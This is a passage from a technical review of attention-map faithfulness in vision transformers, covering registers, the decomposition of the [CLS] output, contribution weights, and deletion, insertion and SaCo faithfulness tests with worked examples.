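| None | 8.7 | 0.99 |
| Five with the highest norms | 36.6 | 0.36 |
| Five random patches | 11.7 | 1.02 |
| Test-time register | 30.9 | 0.40 |
| Empty register | 8.7 | 0.98 |

An extra token helped only if it received the high-norm activations. Conversely, removing DINOv3's [CLS] token and registers at layer 6 lowered the share of unchanged predictions from 49.4 to 3.9 percent, even though the classifier used only the average of the patches.

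Wyatt and colleagues explain these results by the global context that the tokens hold, but a missing constant would explain them equally well. Parodi and colleagues showed, by replacing registers, that a collapse after removing a token doesn't mean its image-specific contents mattered. Filling SigLIP 2's extra register with averages from other images would help decide between the two explanations.

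The study also found that in unpruned SigLIP 2, only 3.1 percent of the five highest-norm tokens in the last layer were already among the top five at layer 3, barely more than chance. By layer 6, 80 percent were. After pruning at layer 3, a high-norm token rarely formed. When one did, it was one of the five protected tokens 92 percent of the time, but only 14 percent of the time when the five were chosen at random. So the position isn't settled by layer 3 in the full image, and it can change depending on which tokens remain after pruning.

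Pruning scores for SigLIP 2 therefore need to be interpreted with care. Without protected tokens, the patches with the highest average impact were in the corners of the image. When the researchers protected the five highest-norm tokens, using the same photographs and weights, most of the impact moved onto the object.

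## How much of the output comes from the mapped patches

Registers take high-norm activations off the image patches, which makes the attention map cleaner. But the [CLS] token still attends to the registers, so part of what it receives no longer appears on the map. We can measure how much the map leaves out by writing the [CLS] output of the last attention layer as a sum of four parts.

### The four parts of the sum

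Let [CLS] be token 0, and let $u_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix that follows the heads. For a single head, the state of [CLS] after the last attention step is

$$z'_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \mathrm{patches}} A_{0i}\,u_i}_{\text{patches}} + \underbrace{\sum_{r \in \mathrm{registers}} A_{0r}\,u_r}_{\text{registers}} + \underbrace{A_{00}\,u_0}_{\text{CLS itself}} + \underbrace{z_{\mathrm{CLS}}}_{\text{residual path}}$$

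With several heads, each of the first three parts is also summed over the heads. The MLP then processes the result. An attention map shows only the weights $A_{0i}$ in the first part, not the vectors they multiply.

Suppose patch A has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, and patch B has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. A is six times as bright on the map, but it adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while B adds one of length 0.2.

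### Measuring the weighted vectors

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij}u_j \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. They applied this to BERT, a language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to [SEP], a token that separates passages, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] contributes little because its vectors $u_j$ are short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69).

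For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths still varied by about 22 percent around their average, but they didn't systematically cancel the weights. So in BERT, the weights are most misleading for the few tokens that attract attention everywhere.

*See What You Are Told* (2025) examined models that process images and text together and found image tokens that received strong attention but added little to the residual stream, the running sum that the residual connections carry. Preventing the text from attending to these tokens had little effect on performance. A map can also make a token's contribution look too small, and this error is harder to notice because the token appears dark. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives examples of tokens with low attention weights but very long value vectors.

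Length alone is also incomplete, because vectors can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the head's total output $o$:

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (A_j u_j)}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = A_j \; \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \; \cos(o, u_j)$$

These shares sum to 1, and a negative share means that the token's contribution opposes the output. If patch C in the example has the remaining weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 0.5 that points opposite to those of A and B, the total has a length of 0.06 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.11.

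| Patch | Attention weight | Length of weighted vector | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.82 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.15 | −1.36 |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared these measures in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. They left attention sinks out of the main tests because deleting them does disproportionate damage, so the ranking applies to ordinary tokens.

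Vision researchers have used both ideas. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) multiplies attention weights by vector lengths to explain a driving model. *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) also includes direction, and combines the result with class gradients across all layers. However, it compares each token's direction with that of its own transformed version, not with that of the layer's output, and it keeps the resulting factor positive, so a token like C would still count as support.

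*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the contributions to locate objects. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so the researchers moved each patch's contribution to [CLS] into that space and compared it with the name of an object in the photograph. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the best-matching patch lay inside the object's box in 65.7 percent of cases. The figure was 21.8 percent with the last layer's value vectors alone and 19.9 percent with the final patch tokens. The attention weights evidently add information that the value vectors lack, since they determine how much each head contributes for each patch. The comparison doesn't include a plain attention map, and it measures agreement with human-drawn boxes, so it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

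### The patch integration assumption

Weighted vectors describe the first part of the sum better, but whether that part explains the output depends on the size of the other three. Reading a [CLS] map as an account of the image representation assumes that the representation is an average of patch features weighted by [CLS] attention. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) call this the patch integration assumption and test it on DINOv2.

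They started with the four published DINOv2 models that have registers, which range from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. On photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they added up the last layer's attention from [CLS] to patches and to registers. The small and base models attended mainly to patches, while the large and giant models attended more to registers. In the giant model, the split varied widely between images, and for some images almost none of this attention went to patches.

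The share of [CLS] attention that goes to registers also differs between models of the same size. Parodi and colleagues found that it was 29.1 percent in the small version of DINOv3 and 30.6 percent in the base version, both higher than in the corresponding DINOv2 models.

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to the output, so Lappe and Giese also set the last layer's attention to all registers to zero. This left a [CLS] output made from patches. They then set attention to the patches to zero instead, and compared each partial output with the full one using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

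CKA measures whether two sets of outputs group the same images together. For each set, it computes the similarity between every pair of images, which gives a table, and then measures how well the two tables agree. If $X$ and $Y$ have one row per image, and each column has an average of zero, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

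The tables are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Suppose an output gives each image one number, and the values for two dogs and a truck are 1, 1 and −2. A second output with the values −3, −3 and 6 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it also puts the dogs together and the truck far away. A third output with the values 1, −2 and 1 groups the first dog with the truck, and its CKA with the first output is 0.25.

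In the small and base models, the patch-only output had a CKA close to 1 with the full output. This similarity fell as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output better than the patch-only output did. For the last attention step, the patch integration assumption therefore holds fairly well in the two smaller models but fails in the giant one.

A classification test gave a similar result. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and then tested it on the partial outputs. With patches alone, it did poorly in the two larger models. This test is less convincing than the CKA comparison. If registers add a similar vector to the output for every image, removing that vector could make the classifier less accurate even if the patches contain all the information about the class. Parodi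 and colleagues warn that setting tokens to zero can cause this kind of problem. Replacing the register part with its average would avoid it. CKA is less vulnerable because it first subtracts the average over images.

Lappe and Giese also show one photograph for which the giant model's attention map looks clean, but the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full attention output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost perpendicular. They note that not every image gives such an extreme result.

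The patches may still have affected the output for this photograph. Suppose the patches contribute the vector (0, 1) and the registers contribute (1, −1). The output is their sum, (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the patch part. Without the patches, the output would be (1, −1), which points 45 degrees away from (1, 0). The cosine shows that the patch part alone doesn't resemble the output. Registers could also lower the cosine by adding the same vector to every image's output, so the CKA results are better evidence about the model as a whole.

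### Do the registers vary with the image?

If registers contributed only a constant, a map without them would still show where the differences between images come from. Lappe and Giese found that the giant model's highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, so at first sight the model's registers do look constant.

A few very large numbers dominate that figure, and they hardly change from image to image. Layer normalisation scales them down before the layer computes its keys and values, and the matrices that compute the keys and values can give no weight to the remaining excess. Smaller numbers that vary with the image can then affect the result, as with high-norm patch tokens.

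Parodi and colleagues found that registers from other images worked just as well as the original ones, which seems to contradict this. But they tested small and base models, where the patches reproduce the [CLS] output anyway. In the giant model, the register part groups images in much the same way as the full output does, and a fixed vector couldn't do that. Some of this variation between images may come from the attention weights on the registers rather than their contents, since the weights also change from image to image and would make even constant registers contribute different amounts. Separating the two causes would require exchanging registers between images in the giant model while keeping the attention weights fixed.

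### When the residual path dominates

The patch integration assumption also fails in the giant model without registers. Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch part and the residual part in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both parts were substantial in the three smaller models, but the residual part was far longer in the giant model.

They then compared the [CLS] state after each layer with its final state. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low until the last layer, which changed [CLS] a great deal. In the giant model, the state approached its final form gradually, and the last layer made only small corrections. CKA again showed that the patch part did not reproduce the larger models' output.

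The residual path carries what [CLS] collected in earlier layers, much of which may have come from patches. The giant model's output could therefore depend entirely on the dog in a photograph even if the last layer's map contributes almost nothing to that output. Attention rollout includes the earlier layers, but it gives the residual path a fixed share of one half, which is too low for a layer like this one.

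In CLIP, several late layers together produce the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, extended the sum to the whole network. Because every layer adds its result to the residual path, the final [CLS] state equals its starting vector plus the contributions of all attention layers and MLPs, ignoring normalisation. They replaced some of these contributions with their averages over ImageNet and measured how well CLIP still classified images.

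Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs in CLIP lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, such as from 75.25 to 74.12 percent in the ViT-L/14. Replacing those of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing the last four as well lowered accuracy sharply. A last-layer map of CLIP therefore covers only one of the four attention layers that contribute substantially.

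These effects are direct, meaning that the replacement changes what a layer adds to the final sum but not what later layers receive from it. An early layer can have almost no direct effect and still be essential, because it prepares the patch tokens that [CLS] attends to in later layers.

The same decomposition can be split by head and by patch. Because the contributions lie in CLIP's shared image-text space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe them with text, and they found late heads that specialised in colours, shapes, locations or counting. They used this to reduce errors on Waterbirds, a dataset in which a bird's habitat usually matches the background. Removing the heads that responded to the background raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48 to 73 percent. This is direct evidence that those heads affected the answer, which a map averaged over all heads could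 not have provided.

### The case for building models without registers

Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models have so much capacity that they finish assembling the image representation before the last layer, then store it wherever they can, in background patches, registers or [CLS]. They did not test this hypothesis by training models. They conclude that developers who want interpretable maps should leave out both registers and the [CLS] residual connection, and prevent high-norm patches by training patch tokens to resemble their neighbours, as SINDER does.

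Leaving out only the registers would achieve little, because high-norm patches would return to the maps of large models and the giant model would still rely on its residual path. The full proposal might work, but Lappe and Giese haven't trained such a model, and they acknowledge it might be less accurate.

Registers also have benefits that don't depend on attention maps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, adding them to DINOv2 improved segmentation and greatly improved object discovery. Parodi and colleagues found another possible advantage in the small model. Setting [CLS] to zero after every layer lowered segmentation from 70.8 to 33.7 mIoU without registers, but only from 71.3 to 70.7 with them. Patch tokens seem to depend much less on [CLS] when registers are present, although setting [CLS] to zero may exaggerate the dependence in the model without registers.

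These gains matter more than a faithful [CLS] map to someone who uses the patch features. Someone who mainly wants to read maps could choose a small or base DINOv2, where the last layer's patches do account for the attention output. A third approach is to keep [CLS] but process it differently from the patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) did this inside the transformer layers and obtained better patch features.

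The evidence against large models' maps comes only from the last layer of DINOv2 models. Supervised models or CLIP models of the same size could divide the output differently. The results also show where [CLS] collects information, but not which pixels that information originally came from.

### What registers contain

In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (October 2026), Drexlin, Hense and Dippel tried to recover the image from the registers of base-size DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. They first trained linear models to predict simple properties of a photograph from DINOv2's features. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation that the prediction explains.

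| Property | Average of patches | Average of patches, and registers |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.735 | 0.820 |
| Colour histogram | 0.288 | 0.296 |
| Tiny 8 × 8 version of the image | 0.211 | 0.228 |
| Broad variation across the image | 0.038 | 0.068 |

Registers helped most with predicting average colour. When the linear model received every patch token separately instead of an average, registers still helped with average colour but no longer improved the prediction of broad variation across the image.

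Drexlin and colleagues then trained decoders, networks that turn tokens back into pictures. A decoder given only the four registers recovered some of the colours and textures, such as those of grass or clouds, but lost most of the objects and layout. Adding the registers to the full set of patches improved FID, a measure of how far the statistics of reconstructed images differ from those of real ones, by 9.5 percent for DINOv2 and 5.2 percent for DINOv3.

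In another experiment, they altered a photograph's colours and combined the registers from the altered version with the original patches. The reconstruction's average colour shifted about half as far as the photograph's had. By contrast, Parodi and colleagues found that even registers from unrelated images made almost no difference to classification or segmentation. The decoder had learned to use the registers, though, so the colour experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses their colour information.

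*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) also concludes that registers, in this case added after training, contain smooth, scene-level information. Its evidence is weaker. It treats the numbers in a token as a signal and finds that registers have more low-frequency content than [CLS] or the average patch. But the order of those numbers is arbitrary, so a slow change along the vector doesn't correspond to a smooth change across the image.

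By contrast, the sparse-autoencoder study by Varma and colleagues, also from October 2026, links the features of registers to high-level concepts and those of "outlier" patches to background and texture.

The study's deletion experiment is inconclusive because removing a register's least active features did almost as much damage as removing its most active ones. The outlier patches are also a weak comparison, since they came from the small DINOv2, which has no true outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the highest-norm patches in that model don't tend to fall in uniform regions, as true outliers do.

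Varma and colleagues found that, after a strong disruption, the same five features became the most active whatever the image showed. They attribute this to a general stabilising role of the registers rather than to particular concepts. Registers could have this role and still contain the colour information that Drexlin and colleagues recovered, because a register can contain details that the model's own tasks hardly use. Both studies used small or base models, so they don't show what registers contain in the giant model, where [CLS] relies on them most.

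## Testing maps by removing patches

Splitting the last layer's output into parts shows which tokens [CLS] gets its information from, but by then each patch token also contains information from many others. Researchers therefore remove patches from the image itself and run the model again to find out which parts of a photograph a prediction depends on.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes patches from brightest to dimmest on the map and records the score of the predicted class after each step. The more faithful the map, the faster the score should fall. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds patches in the same order, and the score should rise faster with a more faithful map. The usual summary is the area under the score curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

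Suppose an image consists of four patches: a dog's head, its body, some grass and some sky. Map A ranks the patches in that order. Map B is the same except that an artifact puts the sky first, although the sky has no effect on the model. The table shows the probability of "dog" after each patch is removed.

| Test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
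| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The misplaced sky patch makes map B worse on both tests. The scores depend only on how the patches rank by brightness, so map A would score the same whether the head was twice or a hundred times as bright as the body.

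Chefer and colleagues removed the darkest (least relevant) patches first. Adding the brightest patches first produces the same images in reverse order, so the two tests are equivalent as long as they fill the gaps in the same way.

The area under a deletion curve means little without a comparison. If a model's score drops sharply as soon as any patches are removed, every map gets a good deletion score, so researchers also need to test removing patches in random order.

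### What replaces a removed patch

Researchers often paint removed patches black, grey or the image's average colour. Few training photographs contain such squares, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange, not because the model needed the missing content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias.

Blacking out parts of an ImageNet photograph can change how ResNet-50, a convolutional network, classifies it. Depending on which patches were black, the network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Blacking out a random half of each image shifted its predictions towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

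Because a vision transformer can process a shorter sequence, researchers can drop a patch's token before the first layer instead of painting over the patch. A patch painted grey still has a key that can attract attention and a value vector that passes on information about greyness. Dropping the token removes both, and the softmax divides the attention among the remaining tokens, which keep their position embeddings. With this method, a small vision transformer still classified the flatworm as a flatworm or, at worst, as a sea slug.

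The choice can determine whether a removal test works. Jain and colleagues explained the predictions of a ResNet and a vision transformer using LIME, which estimates the importance of image regions by switching them on and off. For each network, they then removed the top regions according to four rankings: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the vision transformer, its own ranking changed the most predictions, followed by the one from the transformer trained with a different seed, while the other two changed few.

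This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. Poolpol and colleagues separated the two by testing four removal methods on the same breast MRI classifier. They trained it on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116. Three of the methods painted patches black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, blocks all attention to a patch and so resembles dropping its token. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

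| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did worse than random. The black value lay far outside the range of any test scan, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches were replaced. With attention masking, the gap between the best maps and random grew to 0.176. With white patches, it was 0.077. Poolpol and colleagues write that the methods perform much like random masking when a fixed intensity replaces the patches, which is true for black but less so for white.

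Dropping patches can still give the model information about what they showed. If someone drops exactly the patches that show a dog, the positions of the remaining patches still outline the dog's shape. Dropping tokens partway through the model can also remove a high-norm token that the later layers may need.

### Random maps and the SaCo coefficient

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, argue that the common removal tests have a deeper problem because they remove patches cumulatively. By the time the test reaches the darker parts of a map, the image is already ruined. For an image of a linnet, they compared raw last-layer attention, Chefer and colleagues' original method and a random map. With each map, removing the top 30 percent of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 and removing more changed almost nothing, so all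 three maps got a high score.

Their alternative is the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo. It removes each part of the image separately and also uses how bright the map is, not just the order:

1. Sort the pixels by brightness on the map and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the brightness in each group $i$ to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, and record the drop $d_i$ in the probability of the predicted class.
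4. Compare every pair of groups. If the brighter group caused at least as large a drop as the darker one, add the difference in brightness to the total. Otherwise, subtract it.
5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

With the groups numbered from brightest to darkest, this gives

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

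Suppose three groups have a total brightness of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them causes drops of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is brighter than the other two and causes a larger drop than either, so the differences in brightness, 3 and 5, are added. The second group is brighter than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2), or 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and a random map scores 0 on average.

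Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base, using three datasets. On four common removal tests, random maps did about as well as the advanced methods, and sometimes better than Chefer and colleagues' original method. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image changes into the real one, ranked best on three tests that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on the test that removes the least relevant first. The table gives the SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over the three models.

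| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Chefer and colleagues, original method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
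| GenAtt (gradient-weighted rollout) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| ATTCAT (attention with class activations) | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

Raw attention and rollout are clearly better than random but far from faithful. With ten groups, last-layer attention scored 0.184. Weighting it by gradients raised the score to 0.378, combining all layers without gradients raised it to 0.245, and doing both raised it to 0.456. Gradients therefore helped more than combining layers, as they did in Chefer and colleagues' own experiments.

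The ranking depends on the number of groups. With five groups, raw attention scores the same as ATTCAT, but with ten it scores half as much. GenAtt scores nearly twice as much as ATTCAT with five groups and almost the same with 20.

SaCo has its own weaknesses. It replaces pixels with an average colour, which can cause missingness bias. It also ignores how much two drops differ, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. Because it removes one group at a time, it can miss redundant evidence, such as two dogs in different groups when either is enough for the label. A cumulative test would eventually remove both dogs.

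The common tests may also be better than these results suggest. The random maps in this experiment may have done so well because they ranked individual pixels. Removing their top tenth damaged the whole image, whereas the top tenth of a real map is usually a more compact region. Achtibat and colleagues' test does separate random maps from real ones, because it scores the gap between the two orders of removal, which is about zero for a random map.

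SaCo's correlation with the four common tests was only about 0.2, compared with 0.48 among those tests. So SaCo measures something different, but the correlations don't show which test is more accurate.

### Does the bright region support the prediction?

A region can matter because it counts against the predicted class. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this by removing only the feature $x^*$ with the largest weight, positive or negative. They measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

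$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the weight is positive, removing the region should lower the model's confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive too. If the signs differ, the explanation fails the test. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map fails whenever removing its brightest region makes the model more confident.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, mostly involving text, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a feature. The table shows the percentage of failures for attention and three modified versions of it on three of the tasks: rating Yelp reviews, sorting news articles by topic and answering questions about photographs.

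| Weights | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |

Raw attention did worst, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to its lack of a sign. In the last row of the table, however, multiplying by the size of the gradient, which has no sign either, reduced the failures at least as much as adding the sign did, probably because it selects a more important feature. If the brightest feature hardly matters, removing it may raise or lower the confidence almost at random, so some of attention's failures may come from choosing an irrelevant region rather than one that opposes the answer.

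The common removal tests can miss this problem. For two of the models that answered questions about photographs, raw attention failed the violation test about 40 percent of the time but matched or beat gradient-weighted attention on two common tests.

None of these models is a vision transformer that classifies images. A convolutional network supplied the image features for the photographs. The failure rates may differ for [CLS] maps, but the argument about signs also applies to them.

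### Attention, rollout and gradients compared

A comparison can also be unfair if the test tracks the score of one class, because a gradient-weighted map for that class has an advantage over an attention map, which is the same for every class. In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues therefore also averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. The table shows the results with attention masking.

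| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

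When averaged over classes, gradient-weighted rollout did no better than plain attention on the deletion test and worse on the insertion test. Much of what gradients add therefore seems to be information about the class. But the averaging also ignores the sign, which discards the difference between evidence for and against a class, so it isn't a neutral control. The classifier was also weak, with 57 percent accuracy. A map can still be faithful to a weak model, but the ranking of the methods may not hold for a stronger one.

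Like the SaCo scores, these results indicate that raw attention is better than random and that gradients for the class improve it. Weighting rollout by gradients also helped in Ayyar and colleagues' tests on photographs of Mexican buildings, where it lowered the deletion area from 0.345 to 0.296 and raised the insertion area from 0.848 to 0.861.

The evidence for combining layers is weaker. Rollout did better than last-layer attention on SaCo and in Chefer and colleagues' removal tests, but the two performed about the same on the breast scans.

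Results for Grad-CAM vary the most. It was among the best on the breast scans but scored below raw attention on SaCo. Differences between implementations may explain part of this variation. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran two implementations of Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and measured how much the maps changed when they slightly altered the image. The average change was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with the other. Conservative LRP also had mixed results. It scored almost zero on SaCo but clearly beat rollout in Achtibat and colleagues' removal test, where it appears as CP-LRP.

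### A faithfulness score that ranks nothing

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 images. For one measure, faithfulness correlation, they changed 20 random sets of 224 input features in each image and correlated each set's total brightness on the map with the resulting change in the model's output. A faithful map should produce a clearly positive correlation.

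The average scores all fell between −0.072 and 0.085. Among the 11 methods that worked on every network, none did consistently better than the others (p = 0.57). This is unsurprising because each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so changing it barely affects the output. There were also only 20 sets, and with so few, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies by about 0.23 around zero. The scores for individual images varied about as much (0.22 to 0.25), so the test was little better than chance for any single image.

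The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so a patch that a map correctly marked as evidence against the class was counted as evidence for it. This put methods that produce negative values, such as AttnLRP, at a disadvantage.

Attention rollout can be applied to only one of the eight networks, ViT-Base, because the others have no [CLS] token with suitable attention weights. On that network, it scored lowest of the 13 methods (−0.120) on a related faithfulness test. It was the most stable when the researchers slightly altered the images, but a map can be stable because it depends little on the image, as a uniformly grey map would be. Rollout's brightest point fell inside the object's bounding box in 64 percent of images, compared with about 61 percent for a random point.

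Nishankar and colleagues recommend replacing faithfulness correlation with causal benchmarks, Shapley-based methods or comparisons with the object's true location. Comparisons with the true location measure plausibility, so they can't measure faithfulness. Using larger feature sets and more repetitions would address the problem more directly.

### When attention maps agree with token removal

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested how well attention maps could substitute for removing patches. They dropped each of an image's 196 patch tokens in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell. They did this for three versions of ViT-Base: one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE.

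To test whether a model relied on the background, they divided the average effect of tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average effect of those inside it. A second index used the largest effect in each area instead of the average. They recalculated both indices from attention maps, which need only one run of the model. The table shows the correlation between the two versions of each index.

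| Images and index | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct, average | 0.228 | 0.806 | 0.329 |
| All three models correct, largest | 0.308 | 0.613 | 0.288 |
| At least one model wrong, average | 0.168 | 0.825 | 0.584 |
| At least one model wrong, largest | 0.235 | 0.591 | 0.395 |

DINO's attention maps give a fairly good estimate of how much a prediction depends on the background, but the supervised model's maps give little information about this. Attention maps therefore seem to be more faithful in some models than in others, as Jacovi and Goldberg expected of explanations in general.

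The correlations compare one number per image, not the maps themselves. Two maps could place the same share of the effect outside the box and still differ at every patch. Both versions of an index also use the same box, so a badly drawn box could raise the correlation by distorting both in the same way. Badly drawn boxes alone don't explain why DINO scores so much higher, because the boxes are the same for all three models.

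The agreement may also depend on the task. ImageNet classes usually name the main object, which DINO's maps tend to outline, so the agreement could be weaker for a task that depends on the background.

Dropping single tokens has limits too. Removing even the most influential token lowered the supervised model's confidence by only 0.06 on average, since neighbouring patches often show the same thing. As a check, Kang and colleagues added noise inside or outside the object instead. The two methods agreed on whether the background mattered more than the object for 60 to 80 percent of images, depending on the model and the index. The researchers advise treating attention maps as qualitative visualisations, not as a substitute for removal.

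### Human gaze and useful maps

Ayyar and colleagues argue instead that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, because people read the maps. They measured plausibility using eye-tracking data collected while people tried to identify the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs. They also used 1,000 everyday photographs on which people had pointed with a mouse at what caught their attention.

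Their filtered version of rollout matched human gaze better than plain rollout. On the photographs of buildings, the correlation with gaze was 0.410 for plain rollout, 0.450 with filtering, and 0.489 with both filtering and class gradients. Filtering also improved the deletion and insertion scores, so plausibility and faithfulness both improved in this case.

They don't always do so. On the same photographs, AttnLRP came second when the researchers compared removing the most and least relevant parts first (0.90, against 0.92 for the filtered method with gradients), but its maps overlapped least with human gaze of the seven methods. AttnLRP also had by far the worst insertion score, so even the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results for it. On the everyday photographs, the insertion scores of all seven methods were between 0.515 and 0.518, too close to rank them.

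Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgement to test faithfulness. Their objection also applies to human gaze, because the model may use different parts of the image than people do. Kang and colleagues found ImageNet photographs in which the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. A faithful map of such a prediction has to highlight the watermark, although a person naming the object would look at the object.

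Object outlines have the same limitation, and the result also depends on how one measures the overlap. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map for the Swin transformer fell inside the object's bounding box in every image, but only 51 percent of the map's brightness lay on the object itself.

An unfaithful map can still be useful. A map that reliably highlights lesions helps a radiologist find them, whether or not the classifier uses those regions. The right test of that use is how often the map highlights a lesion, or whether radiologists work better with it. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier research in which radiologists found attention maps useful.

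The same map could do harm if the radiologist used it to decide whether to trust the classifier. Kang and colleagues trained vision transformers on mammograms, and removing tokens showed that some predictions relied on fatty tissue outside the breast. In such a case, a map that highlighted the suspicious mass would look right to the radiologist and hide the classifier's reliance on the wrong tissue.
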